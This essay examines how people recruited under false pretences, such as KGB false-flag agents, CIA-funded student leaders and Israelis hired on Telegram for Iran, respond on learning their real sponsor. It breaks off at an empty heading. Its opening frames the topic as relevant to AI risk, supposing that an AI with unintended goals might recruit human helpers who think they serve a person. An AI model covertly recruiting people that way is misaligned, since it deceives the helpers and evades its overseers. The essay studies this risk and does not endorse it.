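# How deceived recruits respond when they discover whom they really serve

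## Concealed sponsors, discovery and the ways people respond

Intelligence services, and occasionally other organisations, recruit people without telling them whom their work serves. An official might hand documents to a man he believes is from a friendly embassy, and the documents go to a hostile government. A student organiser might run conferences on grants that he doesn't know come from a spy agency. Some of these recruits later learn the truth. They may then stop, go to the authorities or carry on. Why they respond differently matters to the services that run such operations and to those that try to catch them. It also matters to people who study AI risk, because an AI system pursuing goals that its developers never intended might need human helpers, who might at first believe they were working for a person.

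### The people involved

Marta, an invented clerk, works in the harbour office of a small coastal country. A man called Paul pays her to write short reports on shipping for a maritime safety institute. After some months he asks for the navy's docking schedules and tells her in confidence that the institute works with the intelligence service of an allied country. Marta approves of the alliance and agrees. Paul in fact works for a rival state, which also pays the institute's rent.

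The rival state is the sponsor, the state, organisation or system that ultimately benefits from the work and pays for it or directs it. Paul is the handler, the person (or apparent person) who gives the tasks and stays in contact. Marta is the recruit, anyone who works for a sponsor through a handler or a front, whether or not the work is spying. The institute is a front because it looks independent but a sponsor secretly funds it. Paul's story about the ally makes this a false flag, a recruitment in which the handler claims to act for a sponsor other than the real one. Paul is witting because he knows who the real sponsor is. Marta is unwitting because she knows she is passing on naval secrets but not who really receives them. Discovery is the point at which she knows, or has strong reason to believe, who the real sponsor is.

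The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines an agent as a person who spies on his or her own country, as distinct from the intelligence officers whom the agency employs. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* defines a handler as a case officer, a member of staff who runs agents. Both definitions are too narrow here because they leave out the student organiser, who stole nothing, and handlers who are themselves recruits. The museum does include the word "floater", for someone whom a service uses once, occasionally or even without the person's knowledge.

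### Why sponsors hide

Recruiters lie about the sponsor because the truth would often lose them the recruit. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, acknowledged this in a secret 1988 survey on recruiting inside American institutions in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018) summarise and partly translate the survey. According to the notes, American staff had strict instructions to avoid contact with Soviets beyond what their duties required, and many kept away even when they had nothing against the Soviet Union. The KGB hardly ever found a sympathiser among officials with useful access.

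The KGB advised its officers to choose a false sponsor that suited the target. A recruiter might claim to represent a Palestinian organisation when approaching a Palestinian employee. Recruiters who posed as representatives of oil companies, banks and trading firms had the best results with secretaries who were lonely abroad and short of money. With local staff, a recruiter might claim to work for their own country's security service, since they tended to regard working for it as "an inevitable necessity". The false sponsor also had to suit the recruiter. For example, a former diplomat with nationalist friends could plausibly claim to speak for a nationalist organisation.

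East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the MfS, or Stasi) taught the same idea. Its internal dictionary, the *Wörterbuch der politisch-operativen Arbeit* (1985), describes "foreign flag" as a method that deceives the candidate about the socialist partner in the relationship. The method's stated use is to recruit people with hardened anti-communist views and firm ties to their own system.

People recruited under a false flag are very often those the sponsor expected to refuse a truthful offer. When Marta learns that she is serving the rival state, she discovers the one fact that would have stopped her at the start, so if she continues anyway, her reasons need explaining.

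It is hard to say how often services recruit under false flags. KGB officers complained in the survey that their stations in the region used them very rarely. Between 1980 and 1983, staff officers recruited more than 80 per cent of the network's agents themselves, and only 15 per cent came through "recruiter agents", the trained go-betweens on whom the survey's false-flag plans mostly relied. Reports about other services can be thinly sourced. Perry (2012) wrote that officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, carried American passports and dollars and posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a militant group fighting the Iranian government. His sources were two unnamed US intelligence officials who described secret memos, and he identified only one as having read them.

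### Who does not count as a deceived recruit

Some people look like Marta from the outside, but we learn little about her from them. In one case from the KGB survey, the KGB recruited "M", a counterintelligence officer in a North African country, under the Soviet flag. M then approached "K", a technical employee at the American consulate, in the name of the local counterintelligence service. K helped with a technical operation, and when the Americans found the hidden material, they could not trace it to Moscow. K was a deceived recruit, but M knew his sponsor from the first day, so whatever kept M working was not a response to learning the truth.

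K also never gave M away. According to the survey, he feared reprisals from the local services, his supposed sponsor. Nothing in The Interpreter's notes suggests that K ever learned of the Soviet role, so his silence shows that the false flag was still working rather than that his loyalty survived the deception.

A double agent deceives the sponsor by pretending to serve it while working for the other side. The KGB considered "B", a citizen of a friendly Near Eastern country who recruited others on its behalf, a useful agent. It gave him hard assignments and sent him packages meant to test him. Two years after B left the country, the KGB obtained documents proving that local intelligence had planted him from the start and that he had seen through the tests.

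In some police stings, an undercover officer poses as a foreign handler, and the suspect agrees to sell secrets to what he believes is a hostile power. The FBI has caught would-be spies this way. This is technically a false flag, but the suspect usually learns the truth when the police arrest him, and by then there is no work left to continue.

### How the truth comes out

Paul may tell Marta himself, at a time he chooses. The CIA practised this kind of deliberate disclosure with leaders of the American student association that it secretly funded. Handlers have reason to dread the conversation. One KGB agent in the survey, "F", a correspondent for a nationalist party's newspaper, had befriended a local employee of an American institution until, in the KGB's view, only the recruitment talk remained. F kept making excuses to put it off, and finally admitted that he did not dare to reveal himself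 to someone who trusted him. Telling a working recruit that the sponsor was false from the beginning is a bigger confession than the one F avoided, so a sensible handler will mostly attempt it with recruits who seem likely to stay. The recruits who hear the truth this way are therefore probably not typical.

Marta may also work out the truth herself, for example when Paul asks for something an ally would already have, or when a payment arrives from an odd bank. Jerry Whitworth, a US Navy radioman in John Walker's Soviet spy ring, may have reached the truth this way. Discovery by inference rarely happens at a definite moment. Marta can half-know for a long time and deliberately avoid asking the question that would settle it, which is wilful blindness.

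An outsider, such as a newspaper, a defector or a rival service, may instead expose the operation. Her employer then knows too, the institute's cover is gone, and Paul has very likely left the country.

Finally, Marta may find out only from the officer who arrests her, or decades later from an archive.

How Marta finds out matters because she can choose whether to continue only if the sponsor tells her or she works it out herself. In both cases the operation is still running and still secret, so she can go to the next meeting or stay away, although Paul could put pressure on her with the docking schedules that have her fingerprints on them. After a public exposure she can defend the sponsor or denounce it, which is some evidence of her sympathies but does not show whether she would have continued in secret. After an arrest she can still claim that she would have continued or quit, but nobody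 can test the claim.

### What recruits do next

Suppose that Marta finds out while the choice is still hers. She has roughly five options:

- She stops silently. She misses a meeting, changes her number and tells nobody.
- She confesses to her employer, the police or a journalist.
- She continues unchanged, with the same tasks for the same pay.
- She continues on new terms, having asked for more money, safer tasks or a promise of help if things go wrong.
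- She continues while holding back, so that the schedules arrive late or the important pages go missing.

People can move from one response to another, and holding back easily turns into stopping. A recruit may also stop without objecting to anything. The KGB survey describes "L", an American secretary who depended on her relatives for money and supplied information in the belief that it went to a European firm. A local businessman ran her for the KGB. When she had the prospect of a profitable marriage, she lost interest in him and the operation collapsed. L is a silent quitter, but she seems to have quit because she no longer needed the arrangement. The Interpreter's notes contain no hint that she had guessed who was behind it.

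Explanations of why people carry on after discovery come back to four conditions:

- Reframed loyalty: Marta comes to see the rival state as serving a cause that she already holds.
- Money: the pay is worth the same to her whoever sends it.
- Compromise and sunk costs: her past acts give the sponsor a hold over her, and the risk she has already run makes stopping feel like a waste.
- Attachment to the recruiter: she is working for Paul, whatever state stands behind him.

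Being compromised makes it harder for Marta to leave because of what she would lose in future by doing so, which is her exit cost. A sunk cost is already gone whether she stays or leaves, so it should not affect her decision, though people often let it.

KGB officers thought a recruitment based on money was easier to break off than one based on psychological ties or compromising material. They wanted to move agents with purely financial motives onto an ideological footing. In their experience, closeness between agent and recruit stimulated the work but also made the agent too forgiving of the recruit's mistakes. These views are useful practitioners' lore about keeping operations going in general, but nobody tested them on people who had just found out that they had been recruited under a false flag.

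### Who is missing from the record

Known cases come mostly from arrests, trials, memoirs and archives that a government opened or lost control of. The best-known American collection is a database on espionage by American citizens, which the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept since 1987. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, reported that it covered 173 individuals and drew largely on open sources. In a later report in the series, PERSEREC explained that it works from open sources so that the public can read the results. According to the foreword that Small Wars Journal reposted, the database covers espionage and related offences such as attempts, conspiracy and theft of defence information with intent to spy. A real Marta who stopped on the day she found out might well have committed one of those offences, but she would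 enter the database only if somebody noticed.

Known cases can greatly overstate how often recruits stay loyal after discovering the truth, because those who continue are more likely to be exposed than those who quit. Suppose 100 recruits discover the truth while still free to choose, and 50 quit at once while 50 continue. Those who continue go on meeting handlers, copying papers and banking money for years, so suppose 40 per cent of them eventually come to light, which makes 20 known cases. Those who quit leave almost no trace, so suppose 2 per cent of them come to light, which makes one. A historian who collects every known case will find that 20 of the 21 recruits continued, a rate of about 95 per cent, when the true rate was 50 per cent.

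In general, if a share $p$ of recruits continue, and continuers and quitters enter the record with probabilities $c$ and $q$, then the share of continuers in the record is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)q}.$$

With the same made-up detection rates but only ten continuers out of 100, the record would contain, on average, four continuers and 1.8 quitters. Continuers would make up about 69 per cent of the known cases, even though nine in ten people had quit.

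The values of $c$ and $q$ are unknown, so nobody can use the formula to recover the true rate. The distortion also runs in more than one direction. People who confess talk to the police or write books, so confession probably looks more common relative to silent quitting than it was. The 30 continuers in the example whom nobody caught are missing too, and they may have been the careful ones or the ones who did least.

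Even for the people in the record, the key fact is what they knew and when, and nearly everyone who testifies about that has an interest in the answer. If Marta goes on trial, she gains by claiming she thought she was helping an ally and didn't know she was serving a rival. The prosecutor gains by showing that she knew. So does Paul, if he is testifying in return for a lighter sentence or selling his memoirs, because he seems less deceitful if she knew everything. A letter or bank record from the time of the work is better evidence than any of their accounts.

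Sponsors' own files were not written for a court, but they can also be unreliable. The KGB survey was a training text that argued for more false-flag work, and its compilers chose examples that supported that argument. The businessman who ran L told his KGB officer that he was sleeping with her, but later admitted that he had made this up out of male pride. The only surviving account of L's reasons for leaving comes from the KGB, which the businessman had misled.

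## Deciding that the real sponsor is on one's own side

Marta handed over the docking schedules because she thought the alliance would keep her country out of a war. Once she learns the schedules went to the rival state, she may tell herself that a rival that knows where the navy is will be less nervous, and so less likely to attack. If she then carries on for the same reason she started, her response is an example of reframed loyalty.

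This belief is also very convenient for her. Paul has made a fool of her, she has broken the law, and she would like to have been right all along. If she really stays for the money or out of fear, and finds the noble reason afterwards, she is rationalising. Her own account can't show whether she is, because she would give the same account either way and might sincerely believe it.

The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose the rival state starts massing ships off the coast while Paul's payments and Marta's legal danger stay the same. Marta should now want to stop if she cared about preventing a war, but if she was rationalising, she will find another justification and go to the next meeting. A sincere concern about war should also show in what she did before she met Paul, because a conviction that first appears on the day of discovery explains very little.

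A good test therefore needs recruits whose political views were on record beforehand, and a secret arrangement that lasted long enough for the political climate around it to change. The case of the US National Student Association comes fairly close to meeting both conditions.

### The association and its money

American students set up the association in 1947 as a federation of student governments. Its foreign programme grew out of a quarrel with the International Union of Students, a world body based in Prague that communists came to dominate. In 1950 the association and 18 other national student groups founded the rival body that became the International Student Conference. From the early 1950s the CIA secretly paid for most of the association's work abroad. The association's officers ended the arrangement shortly before the magazine *Ramparts* exposed it in February 1967.

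The most detailed official account is *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), a once-secret study by a CIA historian that the agency has released with many passages cut. The copy at the National Archives, which has different cuts, includes Warner's total for the CIA's funding of the association, roughly $3.5 million up to fiscal year 1966. *Ties With CIA Got NSA Deferments* reports a similar figure from Eugene Groves, the association's president when the story broke. He told its 1967 congress that it had received more than $3.3 million since 1952 and that the CIA had at one point supplied 91 per cent of its budget.

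This is roughly a quarter of a million dollars a year. Warner calls the subsidy small by CIA standards, but it was a very large sum for students. The Canadian Union of Students ran its international programmes on about $14,000 a year.

The officers were anti-communist before they received any of the money. At the 1951 congress the liberal anti-communists decisively beat the association's left wing, and Warner describes the delegates as moving towards agreement that they should resist communist influence among students. They were also broke. In May 1952 Helen Jean Rogers, who had been organising among Latin American students, complained in a letter that all their progress might collapse for lack of a few thousand dollars. To decide that the real sponsor is on their own side, recruits must have held the cause before they met the sponsor, as these officers did.

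According to Warner, though, the CIA helped create this shared outlook. Its covert-action office used its agents and money to steer the association towards activism abroad. As late as February 1951, an officer there had reported that the association was "not receptive to accepting government subsidy". So a student leader who noticed in 1958 how well the CIA's aims matched his association's was partly seeing the result of the CIA's own influence.

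### An oath first and the truth afterwards

When the CIA made its deliberate disclosures to the association's leaders, it also chose the messenger and how much of the truth to tell.

The accounts largely agree on the order of events. Kramer reported in *NSA's 15-Year Lie Was Finally Too Much*, the week after the exposure, that the CIA ran a security check on the candidate without his knowledge. Then somebody he had reason to trust invited him out. Ramparts' *A Short Account of International Student Politics and the Cold War* (1967) describes a lunch with a colleague who already knew about the CIA's role and a CIA man who had once been an officer of the association. The candidate thought he was simply meeting an alumnus. They told him that parts of his new job touched on national security and that he ought to know about them, but that he must first sign a secrecy oath. After he signed, they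 told him that the CIA was behind the international programme and asked him to cooperate.

Sam Brown, who chaired the association's supervisory board in 1967, gave reporters the harshest account of the next step. He said the student was then told that he was a CIA employee and would face 20 years in prison if he revealed it. A former activist who never reached that step, writing in The Nation's *The CIA's Student-Activism Phase*, called the procedure a "surprise security oath".

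Karen Paget, a political scientist who later wrote *Patriotic Betrayal*, a history of the operation, went through the procedure in October 1965. She was twenty, and her husband had recently joined the association's international staff. *Spying on Students* (Rohde, 2015) retells the scene from her book. The couple had dinner with two men she believed were former association officials, then drove with them to a house in Washington. The telephone rang as they arrived, and one of the men took her husband away on an "urgent errand". The other led her into a sunroom, told her that her husband was doing important work for the government, and handed her a document. Her husband, who had signed a few weeks earlier, had tried to prepare her, but she signed knowing only that she must never reveal what she was about to hear. The man then told her that he worked for the CIA and was her husband's case officer.

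By this stage it was awkward to say no. Paget recalled in an interview, Salon's *I couldn’t help but be surprised* (2015), that her husband had known nothing about the CIA when he took the job. The presidents had just won an election, and people who have already agreed to something tend to stick to it when the terms get worse, a tendency psychologists have tested in low-ball experiments. Under the official procedure, students also had to sign a promise of secrecy before anyone mentioned the CIA, so they could not knowingly turn it down until they had agreed to keep quiet about it.

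The people who told staff members about the CIA's role also presented the agency as being on their side. According to Ramparts, they said the staff's reports on foreign student leaders would help put a more enlightened foreign policy before senior people in Washington. Richard Stearns, the international vice-president under Groves, wrote later in 1967 that the CIA men were intelligent and often very liberal, and that they seemed to want the same things as the association. Recruits heard much less about what happened to their reports. Paget told Salon that former participants still don't know who in the agency read the reports, and that this deeply troubles many of them.

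A recruit with doubts had few people to discuss them with. In *The Battle for Members*, a set of notes to her book, Paget records a rule that witting people should not acknowledge their status even to one another, though they often broke it.

Accounts differ on who went through this procedure. *Time* reported in 1967 that only the presidents and a couple of other top officers knew. Paget regards that as part of the cover story, because the CIA also told many of the international staff, the overseas representatives, and graduates of a summer seminar that was also a screening exercise. She says it always told the president and the international vice-president. Michael Wood, the staff member who took the story to *Ramparts*, was sure that the international vice-president of 1959–60 had known nothing, but Wood did not join the staff until 1965.

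### Twelve presidents who stood by it

On 25 February 1967, eleven days after the story broke, twelve former presidents jointly defended the arrangement. The signatories included all but one of the presidents from 1952 to 1964, according to The Baltimore Sun's *12 Past N.S.A. Heads Defend Secret Funds* (1967). They called the claim that the CIA had "trapped" or "duped" them "arrant nonsense". They said the CIA had fully informed each of them after his election, and each had authorised the relationship to continue because there was no other realistic source of funds. They said they would have let the international programme die if the money had come with conditions, and that, as a safeguard, each had made sure the next senior officers learned of the link and could reconsider it every year.

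Brown complained that the presidents were informed after the election. The former presidents agreed that this was the order of events but didn't think it had wronged them.

There are good reasons to discount the statement. Rohde points out that the signatories did not mention that they had all taken the secrecy oath, or that each had either become a career CIA agent or worked for the agency after his presidency. He also writes that the CIA gathered them as part of its damage control, whereas Dennis Shaul, the former president who presented the statement, insisted that they had acted entirely on their own initiative.

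At least two of the signers were defending their employer or paymaster as well as their younger selves. Harry Lunn ran a foundation that passed CIA money to the association, and he had vehemently denied this to *Ramparts* shortly before he signed. Robert Kiley, one of the two men at Paget's dinner, was by then the head of the CIA branch that dealt with students.

The presidents' actions at the time are better evidence than their statements in 1967. Each learned the truth, served out his year and helped to bring in his successor. The exposure also produced a nearly complete list of those who found out, which spy trials almost never do. The collections of espionage cases described earlier miss people who found out and slipped away, but the presidents' names were public all along, so one who had quit in disgust would be easy to find. Twelve of the thirteen presidents between 1952 and 1964 carried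 on and still approved in 1967. The newspaper did not explain why the thirteenth was missing from the list.

The signatories' argument about independence is weaker. They pointed out that the association had often contradicted US foreign policy while taking the money, and inferred that the CIA had not controlled it. But the CIA wanted them to disagree with Washington some of the time. An internal CIA history quoted by Warner describes "the public exhibition of unorthodox views" as a potent weapon against communist uniformity. Hudson Institute's *War of Words* quotes Paget's remark that the association earned more respect among foreign students the more it distanced itself from official policy. The historian Hugh Wilford says in Spyscape's *The Mighty Wurlitzer* that the CIA's private partners often had their own reasons for fighting communism and were hard to control completely. So the presidents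 could be sincere about their independence while still being useful to the CIA.

Self-interest is the main rival explanation for why they stayed. Former presidents and officers could get "scholarships" of about $3,000 a year, which in practice paid them to travel for the association. Others found careers in government. Some served five years with the agency, which exempted them from military service, and several told Paget frankly that this had kept them out of the Korean War.

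Avoiding the draft is a weaker alternative explanation for accepting the CIA than it may seem, because people who didn't know about the CIA were protected too. The National Archives copy of Warner's history suggests that a CIA officer probably saved Allard Lowenstein from conscription in 1951, when he was president of the association and knew nothing of the CIA's role. According to Ramparts, none of the association's staff were drafted in 1965–66, whether they knew about the CIA or not. A young man could keep his ordinary deferment by staying in his job, without believing in the CIA or even knowing about it.

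Most accounts of the affair include other defenders, but they tell us less about how recruits react to finding out. The best known is Gloria Steinem, later a leading feminist, who organised Americans to oppose the communists at youth festivals in Vienna and Helsinki. In 1967 she told *Newsweek*, "If I had the choice, I would do it again." Rohde describes her as a recruit who knowingly cooperated. Unless she began the work before she knew of the CIA's role, her case shows how attractive its aims were to a young liberal, but not how anyone responds to discovering it. Paul Danish, who was on the association's staff in 1966, wrote in *Covert Action 5* (Danish, 2015) that the students had "nothing to be ashamed of", whether they had known or not. He rests much of his case on how the Cold War ended, which nobody could have known when they signed.

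### Sherburne, Wood and Groves

In a motel room in Arlington in 1965, the CIA took a pledge from Philip Sherburne and then told him the facts. Time reported that the truth struck him as "destructive of a democratic organization". *Ramparts*, relying on Wood's memory of what Sherburne had told him, reported that Sherburne was at first friendly but reserved, and willing to take the money as long as he controlled the programmes. Sherburne's testimony to a Senate committee makes the break sound planned. He said that Stephen Robbins, his predecessor as president, had urged him to run with a scheme for raising new funds so that the association could cut its tie to the CIA.

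In practice Sherburne began by bargaining. He asked the CIA to treat its subsidy like an ordinary foundation grant, paying for specified projects plus 20 per cent for overheads. He cabled the Soviet student union to propose a meeting in Moscow, and a CIA officer rebuked him for not asking first, since the KGB would read the cable as a change in American policy. When grants from the CIA's foundations began to arrive late, he held back the association's dues to the International Student Conference. The CIA cut its funding, and Warner records that Sherburne was unhappy because he had planned on a bigger subsidy. This suggests that he was not yet determined to leave. He probably wanted the connection on much looser terms and gave up on it by stages.

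He then began trying to make the association solvent. He hired eight fundraisers, told them he could pay them for two months, and sent them out to raise the rest. They raised $300,000 according to the National Archives copy, or $400,000 according to *Time*. In July 1966 he told Vice-President Hubert Humphrey about the CIA and asked for help. Humphrey wrote to some of the richest businessmen in America, but only a few hundred dollars came in.

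In March 1966, over lunch in a Washington restaurant, Sherburne broke his oath and told Michael Wood the secret. Wood ran the association's fundraising and had threatened to resign. He couldn't understand why its applications for huge grants were so slapdash, or why Sherburne kept him away from the foundations. When Sherburne mentioned relationships with certain government agencies, Wood asked at once whether he meant the CIA.

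Accounts differ on why Sherburne told Wood. In Wood's account in Ramparts, Sherburne didn't want to lose him and also wanted a friend outside the secret to talk to. Kramer thought Wood needed to know so that he could look for replacement money. Warner believes that Sherburne was trying to keep the peace in the office while he was abroad, and that the confession must also have been an emotional release. These motives are compatible. Whichever mattered most, Sherburne confessed to a friend and still hoped the matter would end quietly, and he refused when Wood pressed him to make a public statement.

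Wood did not go to the press straight away either. He stayed in his job for about six months and later counted himself among those who had "for a time" knowingly taken part. The association dismissed him in September 1966, and that autumn he took a 50-page memorandum to *Ramparts*.

Warner suspects that Wood simply wanted revenge, but his source is a report by Groves, whose administration had dismissed Wood. Before the association's officers admitted the story was true, they had also told their staff that Wood was inventing it out of revenge. In Kramer's more sympathetic account, Wood could not explain the shrinking CIA money to board members who knew nothing of the CIA, so they concluded that he was incompetent. If so, the secret CIA funding gave rise to both his grievance and his principled objection. Wood wrote that he had betrayed a close friend's trust, but that his duty as a citizen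 had to come first.

Of the three, Groves, who succeeded Sherburne in the autumn of 1966, is the most useful for distinguishing the effect of loyalty from that of the oath, because he had learned about the CIA unofficially and had signed nothing. He and his colleagues had already decided to end the relationship as quickly and quietly as they could, but he agreed to keep working with the CIA on two programmes while he strengthened the association's finances. He feared that a sudden break would bankrupt the association, deprive it of its subsidised offices and expose its young male staff to the draft.

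When Groves learned that *Ramparts* had the story, he and Sherburne spent days pleading with Wood to retract it. They wanted to protect the association and feared for the safety of an exchange student in Poland. Warner thinks they cared little about damage to the CIA itself, but *Ramparts* reported that the association's officers had argued that exposure would hurt the agency's liberal wing. On 13 February 1967 Groves gave in and confirmed the story to the *New York Times*. A few weeks later he was calling for a congressional investigation.

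Sherburne signed the oath and told a friend within about a year, while Groves never signed it and kept quiet for months. An oath was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to keep someone silent, although Groves and his colleagues later left out some names and details for fear of prosecution. In October 1966, an outside observer would have seen that Groves, as president, was still cooperating with the CIA, and could easily have thought him loyal.

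### Patriotic choice or ethical trap

At a press conference on 17 February, Brown accused the CIA of "trapping" students into covert work and putting them under "fantastic pressures" to keep quiet, and he called their position an "ethical trap". The twelve former presidents were answering him. The former presidents had reputations and careers to protect, some of them inside the CIA. The younger officers needed new grants, draft deferments and the forgiveness of members who had just found out that their leaders had been lying to them. Warner noticed that the association's staff wanted both to blame the relationship on the CIA's sinister charm and to deny that the CIA had ever told them what to do.

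Kramer suspected that "trapped" fitted the latest officers better than those of the 1950s, which seems right. Brown was correct about how the CIA got students to agree. It asked them to promise silence after they had accepted the job but before they knew what they would be keeping secret. The former presidents were talking about whether they would have agreed anyway, and most of them probably would have. A president who was glad to work with the CIA had no reason to test the oath and might hardly have noticed it, but one who wanted to consult his members or warn his successor's opponents would have found at once that the oath forbade it.

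As far as the accounts show, the procedure was much the same in both decades. If so, something else must explain why one group of presidents defended the CIA and the next group fought it.

### What had changed by 1966

The early recruits signed during the Korean War, when Stalin was alive or had just died. By 1965 the association's congress was passing resolutions against the escalation in Vietnam and the American intervention in the Dominican Republic. The 1966 congress demanded an immediate bombing halt and an end to the peacetime draft. Sherburne and Groves thought the CIA's preoccupation with the Prague-based student union was a relic. According to the National Archives copy of Warner's history, the alliance dissolved when the association abandoned the anti-communist liberalism that still prevailed at the agency.

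Paget's interviews fit this well. She told Salon that participants from before the late 1950s still support what they did with few reservations, while those who served between 1958 and 1967 are far more critical, often devastatingly so, even when they defend their original motives. Kiley, who led the association at the end of the 1950s and signed the 1967 statement, told her that the agency's refusal of all contact with the communist student body had been truly paranoid. Everyone she interviewed was looking back long afterward and knew how the Cold War had turned out, so hindsight alone can't explain the difference between the two groups.

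Some of the change may have been about means rather than ends, since a recruit can agree with everything the sponsor wants and still leave because he hates the lying. The CIA was often content for the association to take liberal positions, and one staff member went to jail in Spain for joining a protest against Franco while on an assignment the agency had cleared. *Ramparts* conceded that most participants had very little feeling of having sold out their convictions. But in Warner's account, the newer officers couldn't stomach deceiving their friends and members. Wood wrote about having to change the subject, day after day, whenever an unwitting colleague came into the room.

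An ambitious student politician in 1966 also had a self-interested reason to drop the CIA, even if he still liked it, because the secret was leaking. In 1964 a congressman had publicly named several of the foundations that carried CIA money. The radical Students for a Democratic Society had gone through the association's annual reports and announced that the association must be taking covert government funds. Warner thinks Sherburne's moral unease was mixed with the knowledge that his influence depended on keeping up with campus opinion.

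However, the Vietnam War had made jobs at the association more valuable to young men, because they came with a draft deferment. The officers therefore had a strong self-interested reason to keep the CIA happy. Shortly after the CIA's role was exposed, the draft authorities rejected the association's appeal on behalf of six staff members. The officers suspected that the CIA had arranged this, though according to Warner it had not. They had known that they might lose their deferments, and they broke with the CIA anyway. Changed convictions seem to have been the main reason for the break, with fear of exposure affecting when and how quietly the officers tried to leave.

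The case does not quite pass the test set for Marta, which requires one person who stays while the sponsor's aims are close to her own and leaves when they diverge. In the association, the people who stayed and the people who left were mostly different. The presidents of the 1950s never left, and in 1967 Shaul said that he would still take the money if he were president. He described the new leaders as "an altogether different student generation". Sherburne and Groves had never shared the agency's outlook as fully as the earlier presidents had. The record strongly supports the claim that recruits continue when their aims match the sponsor's and pull away when they don't. It contains much less about people who changed their minds partway through. Sherburne is the exception, and he may have intended to leave from the start.

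### When the real sponsor is an enemy

The students also had an easier truth to accept than Marta does. Their hidden sponsor was a branch of their own elected government, and two successive presidents had approved of the programme. A recruit under a false flag typically learns that he has been serving the side he meant to oppose. He may still persuade himself that the two sides want the same thing, but that is much harder.

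It is unclear whether the KGB or the Stasi ever taught their officers to tell such recruits the truth, as the CIA did. Neither the KGB's survey nor the Stasi's dictionary advises officers to reveal the real sponsor later. The KGB wanted its paid agents to work from ideological conviction, which might eventually have required officers to tell a false-flag recruit the truth, but this was a general aim rather than an instruction to do so.

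Any service that tried it would need to pick its recruits carefully, as the CIA's experience suggests. The agency investigated students before it told them anything, and passed over those who seemed unsuitable. Wood was one of them. He should have been told about the CIA when he took over the fundraising, but its officers and his own colleagues judged him politically unreliable and did not tell him. Sherburne then told him over lunch, without a security check or an oath, and Wood went to *Ramparts* before the end of the year.

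## Suspicion and payment among people hired online

People who take odd jobs from strangers online are seldom told whom they are working for, whereas the CIA usually told student leaders in a single conversation, on a day it chose. Israeli prosecutors have charged dozens of people with running paid errands for Iranian intelligence, and many began by answering what looked like a job advertisement on the messaging app Telegram. The handlers called themselves David, Michael or Anna and didn't mention Iran. The recruits had to work out the sponsor from the tasks, and they could choose not to think about it.

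### Between not knowing and knowing

Suppose Marta's payments start to come from a bank in the rival state's capital. If she trusts Paul completely and never checks where the money comes from, she is ignorant of the real sponsor. If she looks up the bank and draws the obvious conclusion, she knows. If she already doubts Paul and leaves the bank statement in its envelope because of those doubts, she is wilfully blind. She isn't wilfully blind merely because a sharper clerk might have begun to doubt Paul months earlier.

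Israeli law draws similar boundaries. Under section 20 of the *Penal Law 5737-1977* (1977), a person who suspected the nature of his conduct, or suspected that the circumstances that make it a crime might be present, is treated as having been aware of them if he "failed to clarify the matter". A court must therefore find that the defendant himself had a suspicion and did nothing to resolve it. Judges can presume suspicion from circumstances that would normally arouse it, but the defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that he had none. A defendant who failed to notice what an ordinary person would have noticed was merely negligent, and under section 21 negligence is not enough for a felony, an offence carrying more than three years in prison.

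This rule decided the case of Elimelech Stern, a religious student from Beit Shemesh. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), he was the first person convicted and sentenced in Israel in the wave of Iranian cases after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. For most of June 2024 he carried out tasks for a Telegram contact called Anna Elena, who paid him in cryptocurrency. He admitted the acts but argued that he had not known for certain that she worked for a hostile state. Judge Chana Miriam Lomp found that he had at least suspected that she worked for a foreign intelligence service. "He preferred to turn a blind eye," she wrote, because he neither broke off contact nor made an inquiry that could have settled the matter. Israel National News reported that his suspicion had grown as the tasks became more obviously related to security. The court sentenced him to three years in prison.

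The court could convict Stern whether he knew that Anna served a foreign state or only suspected it, however weakly. But suspicion is weaker evidence than knowledge about how people respond to discovery. If Stern was almost certain about Anna, he carried on after discovery, but if he thought it barely possible that she served a foreign state, he was taking a chance on an innocent explanation.

Some recruits avoid asking whom they work for because a clear answer would oblige them to stop, while others don't ask because they would carry on regardless. If the handler openly admitted the truth, he would probably lose the first group and keep the second, but until then the two look the same from the outside.

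### From supermarket prices to a politician's street

Prosecutors describe a similar progression in many cases. The Jerusalem Post reported one in which a 40-year-old man from Rishon LeZion answered a notice in a Telegram group about paid "projects". A contact called David asked him to photograph prices in supermarkets and pharmacies, and to record how to buy the prepaid SIM cards sold to tourists. Each task earned him about $120 to $140. David praised the work and offered better-paid jobs, such as filming pedestrians near shopping centres for long periods, which the man sometimes did with his phone hidden. He then bought a dashboard camera for 2,500 shekels and gave David remote access to it. He got $927 for this, but the camera would have used up most of the money. The next day he drove repeatedly along the street where Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, lives, while David sent him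 instructions in real time. All of this took a few weeks.

Prosecutors allege that the man acted knowingly, but the newspaper's account describes no moment when he found out. Market research could plausibly cover supermarket prices and, less plausibly, pedestrians, but not the entrance to Bennett's house. By the time David asked for that, he had been paying the man reliably for weeks, and the man had a new camera in his car. The man would probably have found the request much easier to refuse if it had come first.

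The gradual start also filters the recruits. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* (2026) cites a CNN investigation, which found that handlers send thousands of messages and then concentrate on the people willing to continue. Anyone who dislikes the first strange request can stop replying, and neither side has lost much. The people who end up filming army bases are therefore those who weren't put off by several earlier odd requests.

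Counts of the defendants vary. Police said in February 2026 that prosecutors had filed about 40 such indictments, involving some 70 people, since October 2023. CNN counted at least 60 people by May. *Iran’s Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) mentioned only dozens of arrests in August, as did *IDF soldier charged over spying for Iran in exchange for cryptocurrency* (Fabian) in late October. The police figure is the highest specific count of people charged, but it must now be too low because prosecutors have brought several more cases since February.

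The typical pay is also uncertain. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, says recruits earned a few hundred dollars at most in nearly all cases. That is closer to the price of a single task than to the totals in many indictments, which often reach several thousand dollars. In a case reported in JNS's *Israeli accused of contacting Iranian foreign agent*, prosecutors said that one man had earned $12,000 in four months. Newspapers may also give larger cases more attention. Overall, an easy task seems to have paid between about $30 and several hundred dollars, and people who kept going for months could earn thousands.

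### When they guessed, and what they did

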